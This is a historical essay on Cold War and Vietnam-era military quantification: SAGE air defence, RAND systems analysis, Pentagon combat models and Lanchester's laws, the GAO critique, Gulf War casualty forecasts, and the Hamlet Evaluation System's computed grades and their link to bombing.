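The exercises were meant to train the defence, but Johnson (2025), in *Operation Sky Shield*, finds that they also exposed weaknesses in Strategic Air Command's own tactics. Its bombers still relied on high-altitude formations like those of the Second World War. The command learned from the exercises to get past air defences with single aircraft flying low.

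Jamming had been a known weakness for years. According to NORAD's 1963 history of its work on the problem, Strategic Air Command aircraft flew through the defences in October 1956 and January 1957, dropping chaff and transmitting on the radars' frequencies. They completely jammed radars and almost eliminated interceptions under close control from the ground. SAGE was not yet operating, but it would depend on the same radar network.

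Tests in 1958 showed that modified radars could cope better, but money was short and engineers had to ensure that each change worked with SAGE. By the end of 1962, NORAD had modified 25 of the 135 height-finding radars on its list and none of the 124 smaller sets meant to fill gaps at low altitude. The most damaging countermeasure in Sky Shield was chaff, metal-coated filaments that reflect radar signals and produce a mass of false returns. A program that builds tracks by joining one return to the next can join the wrong ones. The defenders had to go back to tracking by hand, and the bombers remained hidden until they were well within bomb-release range.

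The exercises showed little about what would happen if the Soviets destroyed the direction centres, because the planners left out simulated nuclear explosions and other battle damage. Concern about losing the centres arose because they stood above ground, on or beside major air bases that an enemy would probably attack anyway. The Air Force had begun a plan for centres hundreds of feet underground but suspended it late in 1959. In June 1961 the Secretary of Defense ordered measures to make the system more likely to survive. According to NORAD's official history, the Pentagon approved a backup, called BUIC, in March 1962. Its first stage, completed that year, returned to manual control from radar stations and similar sites.

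### The change from bombers to missiles

SAGE's designers assumed that an attack would take hours to arrive. A bomber flying at 600 miles an hour needed more than two hours to get from the American radar line in the Arctic, near the 69th parallel, to the US border at the 49th. A long-range ballistic missile could arrive from the Soviet Union in about half an hour, and SAGE had no weapon to direct against it, because it flew too high and too fast for an interceptor or a Bomarc missile.

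Missiles also endangered the defence against bombers. If they destroyed the direction centres first, interceptors would have no computers to guide them when the bombers arrived. BUIC's planners had this order of attack in mind.

Meanwhile the Soviet Union had put its money into missiles, and the mass bomber raids that SAGE was built to meet became less likely. In 1963, however, NORAD estimated that the Soviet Union could still put about 200 bombers over North America on two-way missions, and expected it to keep some for reconnaissance and attacks on small targets. This remaining threat helps explain why six SAGE centres stayed open until 1983. NORAD bought separate computers to warn of missiles, and these later produced false alarms.

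### Why it fell short

Technical limits explain much of the poor performance in Sky Shield, since the radars lost low-flying aircraft and chaff defeated automatic tracking. They explain the cuts less well, because the Air Force had dropped ten of its planned centres by November 1957 and suspended the underground ones in 1959, before the first Sky Shield. Missiles better explain the later reductions. No long-range Soviet missile was in service when the plan began to shrink, though officials may have foreseen them. Budgets also mattered. According to NORAD's history, Congress and the Pentagon were scrutinising the whole of air defence late in 1959.

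Volmar questions the assumption, shared by SAGE's critics and admirers, that the Air Force had a problem and chose a computer to solve it. He borrows the "garbage-can model" that Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed in 1972 to describe choices in large organisations. In this model, problems and solutions arise separately, and more people have a stake in each decision than have time to take part. Officials match a solution to a problem when they happen to encounter both at once. Those who promote a match most vigorously can have more influence than their superiors. Afterwards, the organisation explains its choice as though the problem had come first.

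In 1949 a review for the Navy's research office judged the Whirlwind computer project unfavourably, and its engineers needed a new sponsor just as the Soviet bomb test made air defence urgent. Norman Kristy, an analyst at RAND, visited SAGE sites in 1963 and reported that people had often said the system "was designed backward", starting from a new computer and then looking for a use for it. Volmar argues that the Air Force did not know it wanted digital computers for air defence until it already had them. He also finds that the Air Force never set a standard for judging whether SAGE had succeeded.

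The manual system was inadequate, and a machine built for one purpose can suit another, so the order of events does not show that the match was bad. The model is also hard to test, because almost any untidy purchase can be described in its terms. Its main advantage is that it can explain why the pattern spread. In the late 1950s the Air Force began nearly two dozen command systems, most of them descended from SAGE. Each looked reasonable to the organisation that used it, but Volmar concludes that together they did not form a coherent defence against nuclear war.

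### What its defenders credit to SAGE

Most historians have judged SAGE a success because of the methods, trained programmers and technology it produced. Thomas Hughes, whose work Volmar discusses, called it a learning experience and traced methods from it into air traffic control and SABRE, American Airlines' booking system. Kent Redmond and Thomas Smith credited it with training thousands of programmers and with advances in core memory, computer-driven displays and digital transmission over telephone lines. They wrote an early version of their history for MITRE, a company that MIT had created to continue work on SAGE, and Volmar thinks it reflects how the engineers saw themselves. Even Edwards, who thought SAGE would have failed in war, accepted that it worked as industrial policy.

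The computers were dependable. The Computer History Museum's *SAGE Intercept Technician Console* reports that they ran more than 99.97 per cent of the time and earned IBM over $1 billion. But Sky Shield's problems were mostly in the data that reached them. Volmar objects to the wider argument on the grounds that nobody could have predicted these benefits when the Air Force made its decisions, so they cannot have been its reasons. It is also impossible to say how quickly the same techniques would have developed without SAGE.

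Battle (2026) claims in *Lines in the Sky* that SAGE transformed the coordination of air defence and laid the foundation for NORAD's future. This is plausible for communications, since centres automatically passed tracks to one another as aircraft crossed sector boundaries. But in the exercises, better coordination did not stop most of the bombers.

Computer-based training was arguably a lasting benefit, although it began before SAGE. Live exercises cost too much to hold often, and writing out a realistic raid by hand took too much work. The Air Defense Command and RAND therefore used computers to prepare simulated raids for crews at the old manual centres. Volmar thinks this System Training Program was probably the first industrial-scale use of computing for military operations and training. RAND's anniversary collection, *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), devotes an essay to it. SAGE's direction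 centres had rooms for training and simulation, and their computers read simulated raids from magnetic tape.

Volmar also argues that these experiments encouraged designers to treat people as slow, expensive and unreliable parts of a machine, and to overlook how much the manual centres had depended on human judgement. When chaff defeated automatic tracking in Sky Shield, the defenders had to rely on the operators again, but hand tracking was too slow to find the bombers in time.

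## Choosing forces by model: from RAND's bomber study to theatre combat models

While SAGE's engineers worked on stopping Soviet bombers, the US Air Force had to decide which bombers of its own to buy. Around 1950 a team at RAND under the mathematician Edwin Paxson tried to answer this with systems analysis. The team varied the bomber's engines, speed and size, the number of aircraft and the way they would attack, looking for the combination that would do the most damage to Soviet targets within a fixed budget. The calculation favoured a large fleet of cheap, slow turboprops, in which a turbine drives a propeller, over a smaller fleet of jets.

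An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose a billion dollars buys either 500 turboprops or 200 jets, and Soviet defences shoot down 40 per cent of the turboprops and 15 per cent of the jets before they reach their targets. Then 300 turboprops get through, against 170 jets, so the turboprops do more damage if every aircraft carries the same bomb. But the Air Force loses 200 crews with the turboprops and 30 with the jets, and a calculation of damage per dollar includes those deaths only as the cost of training replacements.

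Air Force officers rejected the study. Many were pilots who wanted fast jets, and they objected that the analysts had put no value on the lives of the crews. In a 1953 paper, Charles Hitch, who led RAND's economists, named the general error "sub-optimization", which means doing best by a narrow measure in a way that harms the wider purpose. Hitch accepted that analysts have to break large problems into smaller ones, but he wanted the measure for the small problem to agree with the purpose of the large one.

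### Where to put the bombers

RAND's next major bomber study took the aircraft as given and examined where to base them. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) began with the Air Force's earlier plan for 1956. Most of the force, including about 1,600 medium bombers and their reconnaissance versions, would wait on 30 bases in the United States. When war began, the medium bombers would move to about 70 bases overseas and attack from there. They had to move because, without refuelling, they could reach targets only about 1,750 nautical miles away and return, and the American bases were at least 3,300 from the Soviet industrial heartland.

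The analysts compared base systems by four distances: from the base to its targets, to a good point for entering Soviet defences, to its source of supplies, and to the places from which Soviet aircraft could attack it. Improving one distance could worsen another, because a base close to the enemy's cities is usually also close to its bombers. The study therefore assumed that the Soviet Union would attack the American force while the force was carrying out its mission. Under the earlier plan, most of the force would have suffered serious damage on the ground.

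Keeping the bombers at home and refuelling them in the air would protect them, but would need so many tankers that a fixed budget would buy far less striking power. A bomber large enough to make the trip without refuelling would also be expensive, and easier to shoot down. The analysts preferred to keep the bombers in the United States and land them overseas only to refuel, so that they would spend very little time on exposed airfields. This was cheaper than refuelling in the air even after the analysts counted the cost of defending the bases, replacing what the enemy destroyed and stockpiling fuel. They still advised keeping some tankers in case the overseas bases were lost.

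Like the earlier team, Wohlstetter and colleagues looked for the most destructive power. The main difference is that they counted losses on the ground and included an enemy who could strike first. They noted that the Air Force was already moving towards the system they recommended, so the study was not solely responsible for the change. It also did not challenge the choice of bomber, which probably made it easier for officers to accept.

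### McNamara's budgeting system

Systems analysis became routine at the Pentagon after Robert McNamara took office as Secretary of Defense in 1961. He made Hitch his comptroller, and another RAND analyst, Alain Enthoven, became Hitch's deputy for systems analysis. McNamara argued that nobody could judge a major weapon within the budget of a single service. The Navy's Polaris missile submarines, for example, were meant to retaliate after a nuclear attack, as were the Air Force's B-52 bombers and land-based missiles, so the right number of submarines depended on the number of bombers and land-based missiles.

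The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later described how the system worked. According to GAO's *Models, Data, and War* (1980), each cycle had three stages:

1. In planning, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior officers, assessed the threat and proposed the forces needed to meet it, without a spending limit.
2. In programming, the Secretary set a limit for each of the next five years and the services proposed forces that fitted within it. The Secretary's analysts compared alternatives, and he then decided.
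3. In budgeting, the first year of the approved program became the request for money.

Planning thus meant finding the lowest cost for a set level of effectiveness, while programming meant finding the greatest effectiveness for a set cost. Replacing both with a single ratio of effectiveness to cost can mislead. In another invented example, one tank gun is reliable at 1,000 metres and another, at three times the price, at 2,000. The first gives more range per dollar, but if enemy tanks can kill from 1,500 metres, its tank may be destroyed before it is close enough to fire.

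The Air Force's supporters argued its side in *Cost/Effectiveness* (1963), an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The services had long made such comparisons for their own use. Now they had to send the Secretary's office four or five alternatives for each requirement, and often received a weapon that was not their first choice. Each alternative for a bomber or missile force included yearly numbers and costs, the estimated number of targets it would destroy, and the expected losses on both sides. Admiral George Anderson, who had just retired as head of the Navy, complained that analysts were "working at the wrong echelon", above professional officers instead of advising them.

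The magazine mainly objected to what the Pentagon measured. McNamara's office favoured missiles over bombers because they destroyed more targets per dollar, but a missile cannot search for targets that move or have not been found. The article drew a parallel with the Atlantic convoys, arguing that large ones saved ships but delivered less cargo in a given time than small ones. It gave no figures for this, and the question is not settled by the wartime analysts' cargo comparison, which compared convoys only with ships sailing alone.

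Polaris is evidence that McNamara did not simply buy whatever was cheapest per target. The magazine conceded that it cost much more than the land-based Minuteman missile, and the Pentagon apparently accepted the price because submarines seemed invulnerable. Enthoven called the supposed contest between judgment and computers a "red herring", arguing that people ultimately used judgment to choose every weapon. In the terms used earlier, the studies informed the Secretary or at most recommended a choice. The quarrel was mainly over whether officers or civilians should weigh the results.

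### How a theatre combat model works

McNamara could follow the war in Vietnam through statistics, but there were none for a possible war in Europe. Wartime analysts had judged weapons by their record in battle, but a new tank had no such record. Pentagon analysts therefore used combat models, computer programs that calculate losses and movement in an imagined battle.

The choice of battle can reverse the result. GAO gives the example of an armoured personnel carrier that fires anti-tank rockets from behind an embankment, using either a fixed mount or a more expensive telescoping one. In a duel with tanks, the telescoping mount does better because it makes the vehicle harder to see and hit. In a larger battle alongside friendly tanks, the mount jams in the raised position after firing. The enemy treats the exposed vehicles as a serious threat and divides its fire, so the friendly tanks destroy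 more of the enemy than they otherwise would. An analyst who looked only at the duel would buy the mount because it worked, and would miss that its benefit in the larger battle came from jamming.

By 1980 the Pentagon had three models of a whole theatre of war, such as NATO's front in central Europe, and was preparing a fourth. IDAGAM, a model the Joint Chiefs' analysts used, illustrates the basic method.

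1. The analyst divides the front into sectors, each with a force on either side, typically a division or a corps.
2. The program gives each type of weapon a firepower score and adds up the scores on each side.
3. It divides one total by the other to get the force ratio.
4. It reads the day's casualties from a curve, which depends on the ratio and on the kind of attack.
5. It moves the front line at a rate that also depends on the ratio.
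6. It subtracts the losses and starts the next day with what remains.

If 30,000 men with three times the firepower attack 10,000 men in prepared positions, IDAGAM's curves give daily losses of 1.3 per cent for the attackers and 2.1 per cent for the defenders, or 390 and 210 men. The model then removes weapons in the same proportion, so defenders with 200 tanks lose about four.

Adding up scores discards information that the planner may need later. Suppose a heavy tank scores 3 and a light one 1, and a force with ten of each loses 10 of its 40 points. It may have lost all its light tanks, or three heavy ones and one light one, and the army would have to order different replacements in each case. Scoring also assumes that a sector's troops are spread evenly along the front, so it cannot show the benefit of keeping a reserve in the right place.

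The four models differed in more than detail:

| Model | User | Shortest time step | How it calculated losses on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAGAM | Joint Chiefs' analysts | 24 hours | Curves from past battles |
| LULEJIAN | Secretary of Defense's analysts | 24 hours | Formulas based on theory |
| CEM | US Army | 12 hours | Formulas adjusted to match a war game, field experiment or more detailed model |
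| VECTOR | In preparation for the Joint Chiefs | 30 seconds | Formulas using the performance of each weapon |

In the first three models, a commander who had not sent in his reserves at the start of a period had to wait for the next one. NATO's plan depended on bringing up reserves quickly wherever the enemy broke through, so a delay of 12 or 24 hours could decide the outcome. VECTOR avoided this delay by following individual battalions, but it needed about 212,000 items of data per run, compared with 40,000 for IDAGAM.

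More detail does not help if the data are poor. IDAGAM's casualty curves came from 37 engagements in the Second World War and Korea. Fifteen were on Okinawa and only two in France, although the model's main subject was a war in Europe.

Two American officers, Colonel A. D. Hulse and Lieutenant Colonel N. W. Parsons, compiled the original tables of rates of advance in 1954. Hulse studied 20 advances by armoured forces in Europe, and Parsons studied 32 attacks by infantry battalions, whose speeds ranged from 13 to 1,760 yards an hour. Both used only successful attacks. Hulse pointed out that the Americans had air support, while Allied aircraft had largely confined German movement to the night. Both men described enemy resistance in words, from "none" to "very heavy", and offered force ratios only as rough equivalents.

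Later analysts applied these figures to whole divisions and dropped the qualifications. NATO countries ended up with rates of advance that differed by a factor of three to five. If one country's planners expected an attacker to reach an airfield in ten days, another's might expect it to take more than thirty, and they would disagree about whether reinforcements could land there.

### Lanchester's two laws

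VECTOR's formulas developed from a theory that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914 to explain the advantage of concentrating forces. Lanchester distinguished between two kinds of fire. When soldiers fire into an area without knowing whether they have hit anyone, a side's losses depend on how many enemies are firing and how many of its own men are in the area, since shots into a crowded area are more likely to hit someone. When soldiers aim at individual targets and move on to another after each kill, a side's losses depend only on how many enemies are firing.

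Let *B* and *R* be the numbers of blue and red tanks still fighting, and let *b* and *r* be the rates at which one tank of each side destroys the other's. Then:

- with area fire, d*B*/d*t* = −*rRB* and d*R*/d*t* = −*bBR*
- with aimed fire, d*B*/d*t* = −*rR* and d*R*/d*t* = −*bB*

Dividing the second equation in each pair by the first removes time from the problem. Write *E* for *b*/*r*, the quality of a blue tank relative to a red one, and *B*₀ and *R*₀ for the starting numbers. Integrating gives:

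- the linear law, *R*₀ − *R* = *E*(*B*₀ − *B*)
- the square law, *R*₀² − *R*² = *E*(*B*₀² − *B*²)

GAO applied both laws to 20 NATO tanks fighting 60 tanks of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact until one side had none left. The sides are evenly matched if both reach zero together. Under the linear law this requires 60 = 20*E*, so a NATO tank must be three times as good as its opponent. Under the square law it requires 3,600 = 400*E*, so a NATO tank must be nine times as good.

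| Quality of a NATO tank relative to a Pact tank | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 Pact tanks survive | 57 Pact tanks survive |
| 3 | Both sides destroyed | 49 Pact tanks survive |
| 9 | 13 NATO tanks survive | Both sides destroyed |

A numerical advantage counts twice under the square law because the larger side both fires more and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. At the start of this battle, three Pact tanks are firing at each NATO tank, while each Pact tank faces a third of one NATO tank's fire, so the Pact has a ninefold advantage.

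Whether a model uses the linear or the square law can determine which weapon to buy. If a new tank costs three times as much as the old one, a fixed budget buys a third as many. The new tank is worth the money if it is more than three times as good under the linear law, or more than nine times as good under the square law. A tank five times as good is therefore worth buying only under the linear law.

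The Pentagon's models used different Lanchester laws. For missiles fired from the ground at attacking aircraft, CEM used a linear law and LULEJIAN used an approximation to the square law. GAO considered which was right and wrote, "To be candid, we do not know." The best-known evidence for Lanchester's theory was a 1954 study by J. H. Engel, who found that it closely matched American losses in the capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. But Engel warned against taking this as proof, and many later studies contradicted it.

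### The 1980 critique

GAO published its critique in March 1980, after reviewing more than 900 technical reports and articles and interviewing Pentagon officials, military staff and outside research organisations. The Defense Department was then spending about $250 million a year on studies.

GAO began its argument by distinguishing "rigorously quantifiable" problems from "squishy" ones, a term it borrowed from the analyst Ralph Strauch. The range of an artillery shell is rigorously quantifiable. If a shell leaves the gun at 412.3 feet a second and an angle of 45 degrees, and air resistance is ignored, its range is the square of that speed divided by 32.2, or one mile, and anyone can test the formula. The question of what forces NATO needs is squishy. It has no agreed mathematical form, so analysts with the same knowledge can build plausible models that give different answers, and no test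 will show which is right.

The rule for ending a battle is one example. In the type of model GAO described, a side withdraws or stops attacking once it has lost a set percentage of its men. A small change in that percentage can change who wins, how long the fighting lasts and how much ammunition the army needs to buy. Research on real battles did not support the rule. GAO accepted that a model needs such an assumption, but wanted users of the result to know who had chosen the figure and why.

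Often nobody could find out what assumptions a model used. The Secretary's analysts had extensively revised LULEJIAN, and the only record of the changes was one analyst's personal notes. An analyst working alone had used a version of this model to decide how many tanks the United States should hold in reserve for a war, and the resulting paper went to senior decision makers. CEM's casualties depended heavily on an adjustment number, the "k-factor", but its documentation gave neither the values used nor the battles they came from.

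Poor checking also let errors through. In the ATLAS model and another developed from it, aircraft supporting ground troops had no effect on who won, because the equations made the two sides' air support cancel out. Both models were documented and running, but the fault came to light only in a 1973 review, four years after ATLAS was documented.

GAO thought the main causes were institutional. Officials wanted quick answers and seldom paid for maintenance or basic research. It recommended regular independent review, a shared store of data, and common models for questions that divided the services. It also wanted the Joint Chiefs to lead research into how combat works. The Army was planning a National Training Center where instruments would record mock battles between whole battalions. GAO hoped these records would show how losses depended on terrain, tactics and weather.

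The Defense Department had replied to a draft in September 1979. It agreed that assumptions should be open, but said that its existing rules already required this. It denied that senior officials depended on particular models, saying that study directors interpreted the results first and that "models in themselves seldom enter into the higher echelons of decision making". It also complained that GAO had left out simpler comparisons of men and weapons, which were easier to understand.

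GAO agreed that top officials received studies rather than models, and had written that no single model drove a decision. But if a study reports a model's result without its assumptions, the official who approves it cannot tell whose judgment he is relying on. Although the models were formally decision aids, in practice some judgments about how a battle would go had passed from commanders to programmers.

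GAO gave strong evidence of bad record-keeping by naming the models and describing what was missing. The evidence of harm is weaker, since GAO said it was not criticising any specific decision and did not show that the Pentagon had bought the wrong weapon because of a model. On the simpler comparisons, GAO replied that counting weapons shows how many each side has but gives little idea of what would happen if they fought.

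### Forecasting the Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and for the next six months officials and scholars tried to predict the losses that driving the Iraqi army out would involve. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* compares several of their predictions of American casualties.

| Forecaster | Date | Method | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs and National Security Council, according to the press | September 1990 | Reportedly computer models | 20,000 to 30,000 killed and wounded |
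| Barry Posen, political scientist | November 1990 | Casualty rates from earlier wars | 4,000 to 10,000 casualties |
| Joshua Epstein, military analyst | December 1990 | His own combat model | 3,000 to 16,000 casualties |
| Medical staff of the command in charge | December 1990 | Unknown | 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 killed |
| John Mearshimer, political scientist | January 1991 | Comparison of the two armies without a model | Fewer than 1,000 killed |
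| US Army Personnel Command | February 1991 | Unknown | 20,000 casualties in the first five days |

The ground offensive lasted about 100 hours. Roughly 150 Americans died in action during the war, and fewer than 500 were wounded. Even the bottom of Epstein's range was several times too high. Mearsheimer was right, although his prediction was easier to get right because it gave only an upper limit on deaths.

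The models were not solely to blame. The link between the September figures and Pentagon computers rests on press reports and circumstantial evidence. The early official estimates were also probably based on a frontal attack by one Army corps and a Marine force. Fear of heavy casualties was one reason President George H. W. Bush's administration approved a different plan, in which two Army corps went round the Iraqi flank. High forecasts may therefore have helped to prevent the predicted losses. No independent forecaster foresaw how long the air campaign would last before the ground attack.

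The Personnel Command made its forecast in February 1991, after the planners had adopted the flanking attack and the bombing had begun, so a change of plan does not explain it. According to the Dupuy Institute, Mearshimer had fairly judged the difference in quality between the two armies. That difference is hard to capture in a score based on counting weapons.

In 1991 the RAND analysts Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal argued that combat models rested on weak methods, which they called the "base of sand" problem. GAO had made much the same complaint 11 years earlier. The Gulf War forecasts added to the debate, but one very unequal war cannot show how well the models would have predicted a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

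Researchers have since tested one part of the foundation, Lanchester's laws, more thoroughly. Morse and Kimball had written in 1951 that somebody should investigate how nearly the laws applied to real warfare. The Dupuy Institute lists nine tests on records of ground combat, several using the Ardennes and Kursk campaigns of the Second World War. None established the square law, and the linear law did little better. The institute has an interest in the result, because its founder, Trevor Dupuy, developed a rival method and the institute supplied the data, but it says that other researchers carried out eight of the nine tests independently.

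In 2016 RAND published a study of a possible Russian invasion of the Baltic states. Its analysts, David Shlapak and Michael Johnson, considered existing computer models unsuitable because small forces would be moving freely across open country instead of pushing against each other along a continuous front. RAND's own theatre model represented the ground as places joined by links, and an area as small as Estonia contained few of either. Shlapak and Johnson instead used a paper map divided into hexagons, with counters for the battalions, as in a commercial board game. Some of the combat rules still came from Lanchester.

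## The Hamlet Evaluation System: a computed score and the bombing of South Vietnam

The war in Vietnam had no continuous front line to show who was winning. The United States was trying to keep a non-communist government in power in the South against the Viet Cong, communist insurgents, many of whom fought part-time and lived in their own villages. Robert McNamara, who had introduced the Pentagon's new budgeting system, wanted to track the war through figures too, and clerks keyed field reports into mainframe computers in Saigon and Washington. The military used these reports to give each hamlet a security grade, and Air Force planners used the grades when deciding where to bomb.

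### The body count

The war's best-known figure, the count of enemy dead, could be compiled without a computer. Commanders kept it because the United States wanted to reach a "crossover point", at which the Viet Cong would lose more people to death and desertion than they recruited. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin 2017), an economic study of American strategy, lists the Army's other favoured measures as days of large-scale operations, ammunition fired and the ratio of American to enemy deaths. The Air Force counted sorties and bomb tonnage.

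The body count was a flawed proxy measure. A unit could raise it by counting dead civilians as insurgents, and soldiers often could not tell the two apart anyway. In 1970 the Army's general counsel considered whether the count encouraged troops to break the rules on when they could fire, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation. The count also measured only insurgent losses, while the crossover point depended on recruitment as well. An attack that killed ten insurgents and persuaded twenty of their neighbours to join would raise the body count by ten but leave ten more insurgents than before.

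The two policies that needed a measure were killing the enemy and pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control. Travis's (1990) dissertation on the war's official statistics, *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968*, pairs killing with reports of enemy strength estimates and pacification with reports of hamlet grades.

### Letter grades from district advisers

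The American mission in Vietnam started the Hamlet Evaluation System in January 1967, at the Secretary of Defense's request. The CIA had developed it from a form the US Marines were already using. Every month, the American officer who advised each district graded all its hamlets on 35 topics, from Viet Cong attacks and taxes to schools, clinics and drinking water. The grades ran from A, for a fully pacified hamlet, to E, with a separate label for hamlets under Viet Cong control. Provincial staff reviewed the forms and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled them.

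At this stage the computer only stored and sorted the advisers' opinions, so the system's value depended on how much the advisers knew. The Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a research company, to find out how much that was. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) reports what the company's teams found in 40 districts from August 1967. Analysts questioned the advisers, while students from Saigon University interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The two groups worked separately so that nobody in the districts would connect them. The researchers then turned the interviews into grades, using the advisers' own criteria, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of grades, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

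| Grades compared with the advisers' | All topics | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet residents | 0.07 | not calculated | not calculated |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The study's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The advisers' grade was within one letter of the residents' in 69 per cent of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67 per cent. Pool and colleagues nevertheless called the system "basically sound". They noted that the comparison grades were also unreliable, which lowers any correlation, and that the residents could answer on only 16 of the 35 topics. In 20 of the 28 districts where they could make the comparison, the adviser's average was within one letter of the analysts', although the analysts' grades were based on the same interviews as the other two sets. They recommended the system for following trends across a district or the country,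 but warned that particular ratings for a single hamlet were questionable.

The advisers were probably least well informed about the most dangerous places. Seven of the 11 who thought their district's security was low had visited fewer than 60 per cent of their hamlets, compared with three of the 14 who thought it was high. Advisers in 70 per cent of districts said that their only sources besides their own observation were Vietnamese officials and agents. The interviewers had the same difficulty and did not enter any hamlet graded E or held by the Viet Cong.

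The study also looked for inflated grades, since an adviser might want to show progress before going home. Advisers were more optimistic than the other sources about development, though not about security, and their grades did not drift upwards during their tours. The study still recommended that the Army judge advisers on candour and accuracy, and that provincial staff stop asking them to justify changes. It also suggested that advisers start using the reports to identify "priority areas for military operations".

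### A grade from 169 questions

Dell and Querubin say that two studies in 1968, which they do not name, found that the advisers' impressions did not always match conditions in the hamlets. The Simulmatics report may be one of these studies. The government then hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective grade. From July 1969, advisers, their staff and South Vietnamese officials answered 169 questions about each hamlet, some monthly and some quarterly, and a computer calculated the grade. Belcher, in *Sensing, Territory, Population*, calls the advisers "embodied sensors", whose observations the military converted into machine-readable form.

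The questions fell mostly into 19 groups called submodels. For each submodel, the program worked as follows.

1. It started with a "flat prior", which means treating the five classes, A to E, as equally likely, at 20 per cent each.
2. For every question, it held a table of conditional probabilities. These gave the chance of each possible answer if the hamlet was really an A, a B and so on. The program multiplied the current probability of each class by the chance of the answer the adviser had given, then rescaled the five results to add up to one. This is Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
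3. After the last answer, it gave 5 points to A, 4 to B, 3 to C, 2 to D and 1 to E, and averaged them, weighting each class by its probability.
4. It rounded the average to the nearest whole number, which became the submodel's grade.

Finally, the program combined the 19 rounded grades, two or three at a time, until one overall grade remained.

Suppose a submodel has only two questions, with the invented probabilities below. An adviser reports that the Viet Cong did not attack the hamlet during the quarter and that no guerrilla squad is active in the village.

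| Class | Chance of "no attack" | Probability after first answer | Chance of "no squad" | Probability after second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.90 | 0.590 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.60 | 0.295 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.30 | 0.098 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

In the row for A, 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. The five products add up to 0.40, so the probability of A after the first answer is 0.16 ÷ 0.40, or 0.400. The second answer raises it to 0.590. The weighted average is then about 4.45, which rounds to 4, so the submodel's grade is B.

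The result is sensitive to the probabilities in the tables. If the chance of finding no squad in a C hamlet is 0.2 instead of 0.3, the same two answers give a score just over 4.50 and the grade becomes A. The method also treats each answer as separate evidence. Places with an active guerrilla squad probably suffer more attacks, so the two answers partly repeat each other and the program overstates the certainty of its result.

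Rounding mattered again when the program combined submodels. When it combined two grades, it averaged them and rounded down. Two submodels are enough to show the effect:

| First submodel | Second submodel | Rounded grades | Combined grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.70 | 4.49 | 5 and 4 | B |
| 4.70 | 4.50 | 5 and 5 | A |
| 4.50 | 4.50 | 5 and 5 | A |

The first two hamlets differ by a hundredth of a point. The first also has a higher average than the third, 4.595 against 4.50, but receives a lower grade. The rules for combining the three submodels, which Dell and Querubin reproduce as a set of grids, did not treat them equally. Between 1970 and 1971 the designers gave economic questions less weight by changing how the submodels were combined, so a hamlet's grade could change even if conditions there stayed the same.

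The conditional probabilities came from officers' opinions. Memos about one submodel describe a survey that asked field officers to estimate the probabilities and told them they had been chosen to help design "a Bayesian processor." Their answers varied widely. The designers discarded those more than two standard deviations from the mean and averaged the rest. The formula that replaced the advisers' letter grades therefore still depended on judgment. The advisers now made 169 narrower judgments, and other officers had already decided how much each one should count.

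The new method had one clear advantage, which was that the advisers did not know the classified probabilities and so could hardly aim for a particular grade. If they had managed to, many hamlets would have ended up just above a threshold, and Dell and Querubin found no such cluster.

### From a grade to an air strike

The system's designers wanted to report progress, but a grade for every hamlet also helped anyone dividing resources among them. In 1968 the Americans and South Vietnamese began a campaign to drive the Viet Cong out of hamlets graded D and E, and Air Force planners then began to consult the grades. Dell and Querubin base this account of the planning on a declassified Air Force history from 1969, which lists hamlet security among the factors in planning each week's bombing missions. The other factors were the military's goals in the region, the safety of friendly forces, the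 position of American and South Vietnamese battalions, and enemy movements.

American aircraft flew 3.4 million combat sorties in Southeast Asia between 1965 and 1972, most often in South Vietnam. More than half of the air attacks there did not respond to fresh intelligence, and most followed a plan that the regional commander drew up in advance within a quota. Until 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before assigning each sortie. The military then shortened this procedure so that they could assign more.

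Other checks were also weak. Under the rules of engagement, aircraft could attack a village without warning if any fire came from its vicinity. If the villagers were only suspected of helping the Viet Cong, a South Vietnamese official was supposed to approve the attack "whenever possible". According to the historian Nick Turse, whose work Dell and Querubin cite, officials often gave the Americans blanket permission for their area.

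### What the rounding revealed

Planners bomb places where insurgents are already active, so comparing bombed hamlets with others can't show what bombing does. Dell and Querubin used the rounding to avoid this problem. A hamlet that scores 4.49 in a submodel is almost the same as one that scores 4.50, but the first may receive a lower overall grade. If planners bomb the lower-graded hamlet more often, the grade is the likely reason, and any later difference between the two hamlets is probably due to the bombing.

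The computers never printed or stored the unrounded scores, so the economists Dell and Querubin had to recalculate them. They found the probability tables in uncatalogued documents at Fort McNair in Washington. The advisers' answers were on computer tapes at the National Archives, which had survived because lawyers subpoenaed them for a lawsuit involving IBM. Using the tables and the answers, Dell and Querubin reproduced every rounded score on the tapes and calculated how far each hamlet was from the nearest threshold between grades. Their main comparison covers about 12,200 hamlets, each counted only the first time it came close to a threshold.

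Bombs or shells fell in or near the inhabited parts of these hamlets in 28 per cent of months. In the quarter after the computer calculated the grade, this share was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above one. The records do not separate air strikes from artillery. The economists attribute the gap mainly to aircraft because American and South Vietnamese ground operations were no more common below the thresholds.

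In 1969, during the system's first months, the computers calculated the new grades as a trial, but nobody sent them out. Hamlets just below a threshold that year were not bombed more in the following quarter. The estimated gap was −1.6 points, with a margin of error that included zero. If some hidden difference between the hamlets had led to more bombing, it should have done so in 1969 as well.

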